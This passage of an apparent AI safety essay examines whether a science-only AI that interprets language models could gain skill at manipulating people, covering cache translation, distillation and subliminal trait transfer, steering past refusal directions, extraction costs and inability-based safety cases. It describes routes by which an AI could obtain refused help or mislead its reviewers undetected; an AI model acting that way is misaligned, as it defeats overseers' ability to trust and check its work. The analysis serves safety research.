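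Copies of the same model can share caches directly, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), but different models generally need a learned translation. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes an exception for models whose caches have the same shape. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers, with 8 sets of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value, so one model's cache fits into the other without extra training. A matching shape alone would not make the numbers mean the same thing, but these two models also come from the same developer and model family.

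With a trained translator, the models can differ more. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) adds a small network that converts one model's cache and merges it with the other's. This raised average accuracy by 6.4 to 14.2% over the individual models. Compared with having the models exchange text, it raised accuracy by about 3.1 to 5.4% and was about 2.5 times as fast. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each pair of models may need its own translator, so more models can mean more translators to train. Cache-to-Cache also has both models read the same input. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) aims to remove that condition, so that each model can hold evidence the other has not seen.

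Unlike a written description of flattery, this route could supply a judgement about whether the listener has become suspicious. The source model's cache for the listener's last message might contain that judgement, and the interpreter could act on it if the translator put it in a usable form. But the translator has to learn what form is usable, presumably by training on human conversations, and the interpreter would still have to write the next message itself. The published systems connect models that had both learned from human text, so they do not show what a receiver without that background could do with a cache.

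### Distilling the source model

Distillation transfers the most from the source model because it changes the interpreter's own weights. In the simplest version, a teacher model generates text and a student model is trained to reproduce it. If the text consists of persuasive conversations, the student learns to continue them, as it would from conversations between people. The two models need to share only a way of representing text. A developer who kept human writing out of a science-only AI's training would have good reason to keep these conversations out too.

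In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every next word. As in the chess study, training reduces the KL difference between the two,

$$\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid y_{<n}),\, p_T(\cdot \mid y_{<n})\big),$$

where $y_{<n}$ is the text before word $n$, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next word. The text can be entirely about physics and still reveal something about the teacher, because the teacher also assigns probabilities to all the words that nobody wrote.

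Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured this leak in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained teachers to prefer bears, filtered animal references out of the students' text, and had the teachers score the remaining text. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. When they also removed 43 animal names from the scoring in one version of the experiment, the effect fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes. Most of the preference had apparently passed through the probabilities for the animal names. A developer who wanted to distil only a source model's physics would therefore need to restrict which words the teacher scores as well as which texts it sees.

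### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The leak can also occur when the teacher supplies only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that made this known. A teacher told to love owls continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any output that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. It occurred when teacher and student had started from the same model, but not in Cloud and colleagues' tests on independently initialised models.

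A short calculation explains why a common starting point matters. Suppose that training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$ from a starting point that the student shares. Let the table $J$ record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to $d = J^\top J\Delta$, and

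$$d \cdot \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, whatever inputs produced the outputs. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because matching the teacher's outputs may require quite different changes.

In a small network, an actual ability can pass this way. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained a student on a teacher's responses to pure noise, and the student inherited the teacher's ability to classify handwritten digits. This required the student and teacher to start with the same weights. As Chauhan and Shah made the starting weights less alike, the student's accuracy fell, closely tracking the similarity between the two networks' internal representations.

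Language models follow the rule less strictly. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no preference. The gains below are increases in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. They overstate the typical result because they count only students that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (points) |
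|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually small without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

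Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. One of their students mentioned wolves in about 98% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only about 1% under different ones. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the effect can also occur without the add-on. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, and a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. A developer who saw no transfer in a small trial could therefore still get it in a larger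 one.

A favourite animal is much simpler than an ability to manipulate. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method failed to transfer a belief as complex as "AI is superior to humans". However, Feng and colleagues cite a newer paper by Dubiński and colleagues whose title claims that learned capabilities can also transfer. The result closest to flattery comes from Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, who distilled a sycophantic teacher while excluding from the training signal the words that mark agreement and correction. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

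Blank and colleagues' explanation suggests why an interpreter trained separately on science would be fairly safe from this kind of transfer. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Animals whose vectors had no effect when used for steering, such as raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer. The student therefore has to represent the trait already, in a place where the vector can act on it. Every language model in these experiments was trained on human text and already represented concepts such as cats and compliments. A science-only AI would have different starting weights and nothing in its network for a flattery vector to act on.

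That protection depends on how developers build the AI. Trying to remove an existing language model's knowledge of people would be cheaper than training a new model on science alone. If the source model came from the same original, the two models' caches would have the same shape, and directions from one would carry over easily to the other. Any knowledge of people that the removal had only suppressed might then be easy to bring back.

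### Access and interpretation

One way to test whether a borrowed ability belongs to the interpreter is to remove the source model. An interpreter that called or steered that model would lose the ability, and so would one that relied on translating the source model's cache. An interpreter trained by distillation would keep the ability in its own weights. By this test, only distillation clearly gives the interpreter an ability of its own. An imported direction would do so only if the interpreter could already do most of what the ability requires.

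People being manipulated have little reason to care whether the AI has the ability itself or gets it from a tool. A contract is just as binding when a manager negotiates it through a translator. Operators deploy the whole system, including any tools the AI can call, so they need to know what the whole system can do. The source of the ability matters more when they want to fix a problem, because they can quickly disconnect a tool but would have to retrain or discard a student model that acquired the ability through distillation.

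It also matters for deciding what caused any uplift. Let $P_0$ be how well the interpreter persuades people alone, $P_A$ how well it does when it can run the source model, and $P_{AI}$ how well it does when it has also decoded the internals. Then

$$P_{AI} - P_0 = (P_A - P_0) + (P_{AI} - P_A).$$

The first bracket is the uplift from access, and the second is the uplift from interpretation. A program that only copies messages gets all of the first. If experimenters left the source model connected during a before-and-after test, they would therefore attribute the effects of access to interpretation. To avoid this, they would need to either disconnect the source model before the second measurement or add a group that could call it but had never studied it.

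In practice, it is hard to let an AI interpret a model without also letting it use the model. Activations exist only while a model runs, and a capable AI that has the weights can run the model itself. Operators could give the AI only recorded activations, but it could not then test its findings by steering the model.

Interpretation could still add something to access, such as better judgement about when to use an ability. In a harmless example, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions, which removed many wrong answers but also a few right ones. They then used a probe to choose which questions to steer on. In the Llama model, this cut the loss of right answers from 7 percentage points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit on wrong answers that the model had been unsure of. In Qwen, it cut the loss from 3 points to 0.8 and kept 84% of the benefit.

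Much of this selectivity was available without looking inside the model. Choosing questions by how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer gave better results than the probe in Llama and worse results in Qwen. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate that uncertainty. For a persuader, the equivalent would be knowing when a listener is open to an appeal, and an interpreter could get some help with that by asking the source model.

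Interpretation may add more when the source model would refuse a request. Access alone gives the interpreter help only with tasks the model will do, and developers train commercial models to refuse many manipulative ones. Researchers have found directions inside chatbots that control refusal, so an interpreter that can steer the model might get help that the model would otherwise refuse. The ability to manipulate would still come from the source model, but the interpreter might not be able to use it without interpretation.

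## What extraction costs compared with reading human text

An AI that set out to learn manipulation could read about it in sales guides, transcripts of fraud trials, and novels about seducers and confidence tricksters. A language model learned what it knows about people from writing of this kind, so a sceptic can object that interpretability adds no real risk, because decoding a network is a slow and expensive way to recover information that anyone can already read.

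### The data-processing inequality

Let $W$ stand for the facts about people, $X$ for the text that people wrote, and $\theta$ for the weights of a model trained on that text. Training never consults the people themselves, so they can influence the weights only through the text. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(W;\theta) \le I(W;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However developers train the model, its weights cannot carry more information about people than the text did. Extraction is a further step in the same chain, so a report on the weights can add nothing about people except what its author already knew or learned elsewhere.

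The sceptic is right about this for a model trained only on text, but a chatbot also learns from people's ratings of its answers, $R$. The limit then becomes $I(W;X,R)$, and a rating may reveal something about the person who gave it that no book contains. The inequality also compares the weights with all of the training data, some of which may be private messages or pages no longer on the web. An interpreter could therefore learn things from the weights that are missing from the text available to it.

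Mutual information doesn't account for the effort needed to extract information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. If the public key is known, an encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work out either from the other. A real spy has limited computing power and would much rather have the plain text.

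Their alternative begins by fixing $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. If $Y$ is what the reader wants to predict and $X$ is now any signal it receives, then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The first quantity is the average surprise that remains when the reader uses its best available method. Usable information is how much the signal reduces this surprise, compared with having no signal ($\varnothing$). When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, it equals ordinary mutual information. For a limited reader, processing a signal can increase the usable information, as decryption does.

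Suppose that listeners agree to a request when it comes with either a compliment or a deadline, but refuse when it comes with both or neither, and that all four cases are equally common. A reader that can only add up weighted evidence gets 0 bits of usable information from a record of compliments and deadlines. Now suppose that a trained network has a feature that is active when exactly one of the two is present. The same reader can predict every answer from that feature, so it gets 1 bit. The network did a calculation that the reader couldn't do, but it added no information in the sense of the inequality.

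The persuasion probes described earlier are readers of this kind, since they only weight and add the numbers in an activation.

Processing can also make information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may hold a lot of information but little that a given reader can use, if the encoding is highly nonlinear. A file of 100 billion weights is probably closer to the encrypted message than to the plain text. Activations are easier to use, at least for a reader who knows what to look for.

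### What a model has to work out for itself

AlphaZero shows that the data-processing inequality is little help in understanding learning in practice. The program learned from the rules of chess and a short training algorithm, so by the usual measures of information its network contains almost nothing new. Yet weaker copies of the program with the same rules improved when researchers taught them its concepts. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the usual measures miss this because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

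They propose a measure of the structure that a limited observer can find. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, take the program $P$ that runs within the limit and minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log 1/P(X)\big].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining surprise is noise to this observer.

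Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name just before the detective in a murder mystery announces it, a model has to solve the case from the clues, but the writer may have chosen the murderer first and never solved anything. The researchers tested a simple version of this idea. They generated sequences of eight symbols from random tables of how likely each symbol was to follow another, and gave a model the table with some parts missing. The model learned to use the parts it had and to estimate the rest from the sequence as it went along. The program that generated the sequences had the full table, so it never needed to estimate anything.

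Something similar may happen with manipulation. A flatterer knows what he wants from the start but seldom says it. A model that accurately predicts his next line in a transcript may have to infer his purpose from his earlier remarks, so its internals could contain a method for detecting insincerity that no author wrote down. An interpreter that could extract this method from the model would not have to rediscover it by reading the same transcripts.

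This is the best reason to think that internals could teach some things faster than text, but it is a conjecture. A table of eight symbols is much simpler than a conversation. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has acquired, which may or may not help with a particular task. They found that structure made up a tiny fraction of the information in ordinary text, although text had more of it than chess games or images did. An interpreter would have to find the small part of that structure that concerns how listeners respond.

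### An estimate of the price

The sceptic's claim about the computation required is easier to check. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and running it over the same text takes about $2ND$. Suppose that a reader model with 10 billion parameters is trained on a billion tokens about human affairs, the equivalent of several thousand books. An interpreter instead runs a source model with 100 billion parameters over 4 billion tokens to collect activations, then trains one dictionary of a million features on those activations, which are each 10,000 numbers long.

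| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the reader on text | 10 billion | 1 billion | $6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Run the source model to collect activations | 100 billion | 4 billion | $8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Train one dictionary on the activations | 20 billion | 4 billion | $5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Train the source model from scratch | 100 billion | 10 trillion | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |

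On these assumptions, the sceptic is right that extraction costs more than reading human text. Extracting features from a single layer costs about 20 times as much, not including the cost of labelling them.

As the last row shows, the reader has seen one ten-thousandth as much text as the source model, so it would probably know much less about people. All the systems that persuaded people in the experiments had learned from far more than a few thousand books. Matching the source model's knowledge by reading could cost nearly 5,000 times as much as the extraction. The source model's developers have already paid for its training, and an interpreter would benefit from that training to the extent that extraction works.

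### What researchers have paid

Training a small sparse autoencoder is now cheap. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports training one on a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 7.91 hours on a single A800 processor, using about 100 million tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 1.5 billion tokens for each of its larger autoencoders, and each took about 12 hours to train on an H100, a faster processor. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, training each one costs about $36.

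The computing time needed for extraction varies a lot even between similar models. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), training an autoencoder for one layer of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters took 116 processor-hours. Training one for a slightly smaller Qwen model took 352 processor-hours with the same text and type of processor.

Covering a whole model takes much more computation. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total, using more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. By the same rule of thumb, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion training tokens required about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the project used at least $6 \times 10^{22}$. That is about a thousand times as much as training the reader in the table.

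Activations also take up far more space than the text that produced them. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that, for one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, each token takes 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 as activations, or 4,096 times as much. At that rate, 4 billion tokens fill 8 gigabytes as text and about 33,000 gigabytes as activations. The Llama Scope team generated activations as needed and then discarded them. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) because they calculated that storing activations for up to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. For the successor project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports a total of about 110 million gigabytes.

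Labelling features automatically costs less than one might expect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports about $30 in language-model fees for labelling and scoring features in 20 test runs. A full dictionary would cost more. At an assumed tenth of a cent per feature, labelling Gemma Scope's 30 million features would cost $30,000.

Checking the results can take more compute than any other step. The same study spent roughly 84 processor-hours training its language-model autoencoders and 500 to 650 evaluating them at different stages of training. An interpreter could need a similar amount of compute to determine which of its findings to trust.

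Tracing circuits takes still more compute. Researchers usually do it by training transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations. Training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to later layers, takes roughly 210 H100 hours for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 for one with 9 billion. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports experiments that used 1,000 to 1,200 H200 hours, not counting exploratory runs, and concludes that many transcoder features are effectively the network's own neurons.

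Once a transcoder exists, graphing the features behind one answer takes so little computing that visitors to the website Neuronpedia have generated thousands of these graphs. But Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. They also found that transcoders can break up a regular structure. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs show what looks like a lookup table of separate cases. A graph of one compliment would likewise explain only that compliment. An interpreter would have to compare many graphs to find a general rule about flattery, and the transcoder might have broken that rule into separate cases too.

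These are the costs of searching a model without knowing what is there. Someone who already has a few hundred labelled conversations can train a probe on them for almost nothing. Later users can also avoid most of the training costs, because Lieberum and colleagues released their autoencoders publicly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also released autoencoders, which cover every layer of seven models.

### Human text as part of the method

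Extraction and reading overlap, because most extraction involves a lot of human text. A sparse autoencoder learns from a source model's activations, which the model produces only when it processes input. Lieberum and colleagues used text similar to the training data of the first Gemma models, and the Qwen team used its own training data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

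Researchers need text again to label the features, because the usual automatic method relies on the passages that activate each one. Google DeepMind illustrates a feature for online scams by highlighting the words that activate it, including "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding", so one has to read about scams to understand the feature.

Training each of Gemma Scope's autoencoders took between 4 and 16 billion tokens. An interpreter that trained them itself would handle more human writing than the reader in the table. Handling text is different from training on it, but an AI able to explain a language model could probably also learn from the text unless its operators prevented this.

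Operators might let ordinary software feed the text to the source model and give the interpreter only the activations. This would make the text harder to read but would not reliably hide it. Jha and colleagues recovered private information from vectors alone, though they needed a second model trained on human text.

A stricter approach is to limit the text that operators run through the source model. If they used only physics papers, a flattery feature would hardly ever be active, so training would not push the autoencoder to learn it. The resulting dictionary could still help operators understand how the model does physics, but it wouldn't help them find out why the model flatters its users, because that would require text that contains flattery.

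The restriction also works only while somebody else runs the source model. A language model can generate text from an almost empty prompt, and much of that text will be about people, so an interpreter that could run the source model freely could generate its own library.

### Reading the weights alone

Some methods need no running text. A model's word vectors are part of its weights, so Olah's search for cultural associations, described earlier, needed only the vectors and the list of words.

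The same idea extends to directions deeper inside a network. Let $U$ be the table of weights that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next word. For a direction $d$, the product

$$s = Ud$$

estimates how much $d$ raises or lowers each word's score. The estimate is rough for early layers, because later layers may change the direction's effect. If the highest scores went to "brilliant", "wonderful" and "talented", a human researcher would guess that the direction had something to do with praise, without having read a single passage.

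A science-only AI would probably know "brilliant" from optics and might never have seen "talented". If it noticed that the two words score similarly along the direction, it could conclude that "brilliant" has a second meaning unrelated to light. By repeating this for thousands of directions, it could build something like a thesaurus of words about people, but it would not learn from that how a compliment affects the person who receives it.

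Interpreting a model from its weights alone has worked best when the interpreter already understood the subject, as in the modular arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier. For larger models, researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly one feature could influence another, whatever the input, but they have usually found the features by running text through the model.

All the information that the source model has about people is in its weights, but at present most of it is usable only by running the model. In Xu and colleagues' example, running the model on text corresponds to much of the decryption. A more capable mathematician might extract the information from the weights alone, and their theory sets no limit on this, because a reader with better methods has a larger $\mathcal{V}$. The theory does imply that signals unrelated to people would remain useless however the reader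 processed them, but a language model's weights are clearly related to people.

### The choice of baseline

Let $P_T$ be how well an AI persuades people after reading human text, and $P_{TE}$ how well it does after also extracting knowledge from a source model. The sceptic's objection is that $P_{TE} - P_T$ is close to zero. This is plausible for current language models, which have read much more about people than they would learn from an interpretability project. It is also plausible for human fraudsters, who have little reason to train a sparse autoencoder because confidence tricks are well documented.

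The designers of a science-only AI have withheld human text from it, so they need to know $P_E - P_0$, the difference between extraction and no access. In an invented example, suppose that an AI moves opinion by 1 point with no knowledge of people, by 4 points after extraction, and by 9 points after reading, whether or not it also extracts anything. The sceptic is right that extraction adds nothing to reading, but it still quadruples the effect of an AI that has not read the text.

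Usable information can express the same difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* includes a conditional version, which measures what a reader can use in one signal beyond what it already gets from another. The other model's internals may add very little for an AI that has read human text, but they could add a lot for one that has read only science, provided it can make sense of them.

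The cost of extraction matters less with this baseline too. High costs would discourage a learner that could choose the cheapest way to study manipulation, but an interpreter doesn't make that choice. Its operators pay for the computation because they want an explanation of the source model, and whatever the interpreter learns about people is a by-product. The expense may limit how many models they can study, but it doesn't reduce what the interpreter learns about people from each one.

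The sceptic has a stronger case about methods that require human text. If operators give the interpreter billions of tokens of ordinary writing so that it can label features, it learns about people directly from that writing, and the features may add little. Most of the risk then comes from letting it read the text, and operators would be mistaken to consider the project safe just because interpretability contributed little.

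Extraction becomes a separate source of knowledge when operators withhold the text and provide only weights, recorded activations or another system's summary of them. Even then, the baseline for knowledge of people should be slightly above zero, because an AI trained only on science would already have learned something about people from how textbooks explain things and which problems engineers want solved.

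## What a safety argument based on ignorance of people has to show

Operators who let a science-only AI study language models would need some reason to think it will stay harmless. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers set out such reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It cites a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. Engineers revise the safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service, which suits an AI that learns as it works.

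### Inability arguments

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument that an AI system will not carry out a dangerous act. An inability argument is that the system could not do it even without safeguards. A control argument is that the safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system might be able to do it but will consistently behave well. A safety case that relies on the system's ignorance of people is an inability argument.

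Goemans and colleagues' template for a safety argument about cyberattacks starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is too vague to test, so they divide it into scenarios. In one, the system makes a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testing this directly would be unsafe, so they substitute proxy tasks in which the system has to find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable computer. The claim then becomes one they can test, that the system scores below an apprentice on these tasks.

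The template states the assumption behind each step, for example, that the proxy tasks resemble real attacks. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One defeater is that a developer rushing to release a system could choose tasks that the system happens to fail.

Goemans and colleagues begin with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a system that cannot carry those out is unlikely to manage harder ones. For a science-only AI, the easiest is probably misleading a reviewer through a technical report, which takes less knowledge of people than charming a stranger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and warns that such an argument might not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

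### A strong version and a weak version

The argument from ignorance has a strong version, that the AI holds no information about people, and a weak one, that its capacity to manipulate them stays below a stated threshold. Let $W$ stand for the facts about people, $S$ for everything in the AI's weights and memory, $M(S)$ for its capacity to manipulate, and $\tau$ for the threshold. The two versions are

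$$I(W;S) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad M(S) \le \tau.$$

The strong version fails as soon as the AI studies a language model. For example, if the AI works out that post-training rewarded agreement with the user, it has learned something about the people who gave the ratings. The strong version was probably false even before that, since an AI can infer what engineers want from engineering problems. One reader of the 2019 post on human models went further, objecting that any system whose work satisfies people must already have some information about their preferences.

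The strong version is also very hard to test. Mutual information depends on how the AI would have turned out if people had been different, and nobody can repeat its training in a world with different people. In the 2021 dialogue that Bensinger published, a participant suggested counting only information about people that does not follow from physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that ordinary mutual information was too crude a measure and thought nobody had yet invented the right one.

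The weak version can still hold after an AI studies a language model, because the AI could learn that people like agreement without getting any better at misleading a reviewer. But even if the strong version were true, it would not guarantee the weak one. Speed gave AI persuaders much of their advantage over human debaters, and a system that knew nothing about people could still overwhelm its reviewers with claims. Operators therefore have to measure the AI's ability to mislead reviewers directly.

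### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

AI companies have begun to set thresholds for manipulation in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its wording, which gives no number and covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". King calls the level exploratory and says the company measures how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries.

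Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse and has a separate level, under misalignment, for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, says the company updated it on April 17, 2026, and criticises it for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

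OpenAI's position on manipulation has varied. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI as saying that persuasion calls for solutions at the level of society and does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. He found these reasons unpersuasive. However, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

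None of these thresholds fits a science-only AI very well. DeepMind's covers someone using a model to change beliefs on a large scale, but an AI could stay far below it and still mislead the three engineers who read its reports. A more suitable threshold would be the share of bad designs that reviewers approve. In the invented example from the start, that share was 10% for a system with no model of its reviewers. If operators let it rise to 12% after the AI had studied a language model, the chance that an approved design was good would fall only from 69% to 65%.

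Checking that the share had stayed so low would require many bad designs. By the formula given earlier for comparing two approaches, with $\sigma^2 = 0.11 \times 0.89$, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,900 bad designs before the AI's study and another 3,900 after it. Operators could detect a rise to 20% with fewer designs, but by then the chance that an approved design was good would have fallen to 53%.

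### Five claims to test

The weak version is easier to test in parts.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The AI starts with little knowledge of people | Measure how much training a copy needs before it can persuade anyone |
| It learns little more about them at work | Repeat the measurement after it has studied a source model |
| It cannot turn what it knows into skill | Have it try as hard as it can to mislead people |
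| Its outputs reach few people, in a restricted form | Trace every file, message and report it produces |
| Overseers would notice an attempt | Slip misleading reports in among real ones and count how many they catch |

Only the top three claims belong to an inability argument as Goemans and colleagues define it. The other two are about safeguards, so a case that needs them is partly a control argument, and operators should present it as one.

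Relying on five claims may look safer than it is, because the claims could fail together. Suppose harm requires the last four to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of harm would be $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. But an AI that came to understand people well could get better at learning about them, influencing them and avoiding notice all at once. If there were a 5% chance of that, and it made all four claims fail, the chance of harm would be at least 5%, or at least 500 times as high.

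### What the AI knows at the start

Shah argued in the dialogue that human modelling comes in degrees, and that the degree depends mainly on what people want the AI to do and less on whether people help to train it. An AI that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors, whereas one that works in marketing has to learn about customers.

Shah conceded to Garrabrant that an AI learns little about people if they score only its results, such as whether a simulated bridge stands, but learns how they judge reasoning if they also grade its reasoning. Using numbers he said he had made up, he guessed that grading the reasoning could multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten but add only 1% to a marketing AI. Developers who want a science-only AI to start out ignorant of people therefore have reason to choose problems that a computer can score. *Thoughts on Human Models* similarly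 suggests that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to model people than one trained on their text and videos.

Explaining a language model is hard to place on Shah's scale. The model is as mathematical as a transistor, but it predicts human writing, so by subject matter the task is closer to marketing than to physics. Shah's argument therefore supports the claim that an AI is ignorant of people while it does physics, but counts against that claim once the AI starts interpreting language models.

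Operators could try to measure how little the AI initially knows about people by training a second network to answer questions about them from the AI's activations. A good score, however, might only mean that the second network learned the answers during its own training. Training it for less time would reduce that problem, but the second network might then miss information that the AI holds in an obscure form. Testing how quickly a copy of the AI learns to persuade avoids this difficulty, because the test does not depend on where in the network the knowledge is.

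### *Deep Ignorance* and knowledge that arrives later

The best evidence on making models safe by withholding knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They used a language model to list terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all of these documents. A gentler version, which they used in the final stage of training, passed them to a small classifier that decided which were really about dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

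The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. (On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%.) They also used a harder format in which the model did not see the options together. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

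The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtering held up well throughout. Earlier safeguards, which train a finished model to suppress what it knows, typically fail within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, and it soon stopped working even when the fine-tuning text had nothing to do with biology. Fine-tuning on that unrelated text left the filtered models as ignorant as before. This is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge and were not merely failing to use it.

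Filtering gave no protection when the knowledge was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer unaided, and that anyone could answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together. The researchers also trained the models on false biology to make them more ignorant, but this often increased the models' scores.

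For an interpreter, the result with the abstracts matters more than the resistance to fine-tuning, because it receives its own findings the same way the tested model received the abstracts. An operator could truthfully report that training left the interpreter ignorant of people, but the interpreter might still use what it later learned about them from another model's internals.

Neither result fully carries over to manipulation. Specialist biology has its own vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents, so a list of terms can find most of it. But people flatter and mislead each other in ordinary words, in nearly every kind of writing. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity, since other groups found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. Manipulation combines a tendency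 to say pleasant things, which requires very little precise knowledge, with detailed knowledge of which pleasant things to say to a particular engineer.

A science-only AI would be missing much more training data than the filtered models were, so it might take even longer to retrain. It might also learn less from its prompt. The filtered models could read English about every other subject, and they only had to find answers that were in the passage. An AI that has never encountered the idea of hurt feelings may learn little from a passage about them. The result with the abstracts therefore applies best to simple techniques described in terms the AI already understands, such as putting unfavorable results where nobody looks.

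### Hiding information from a capable learner

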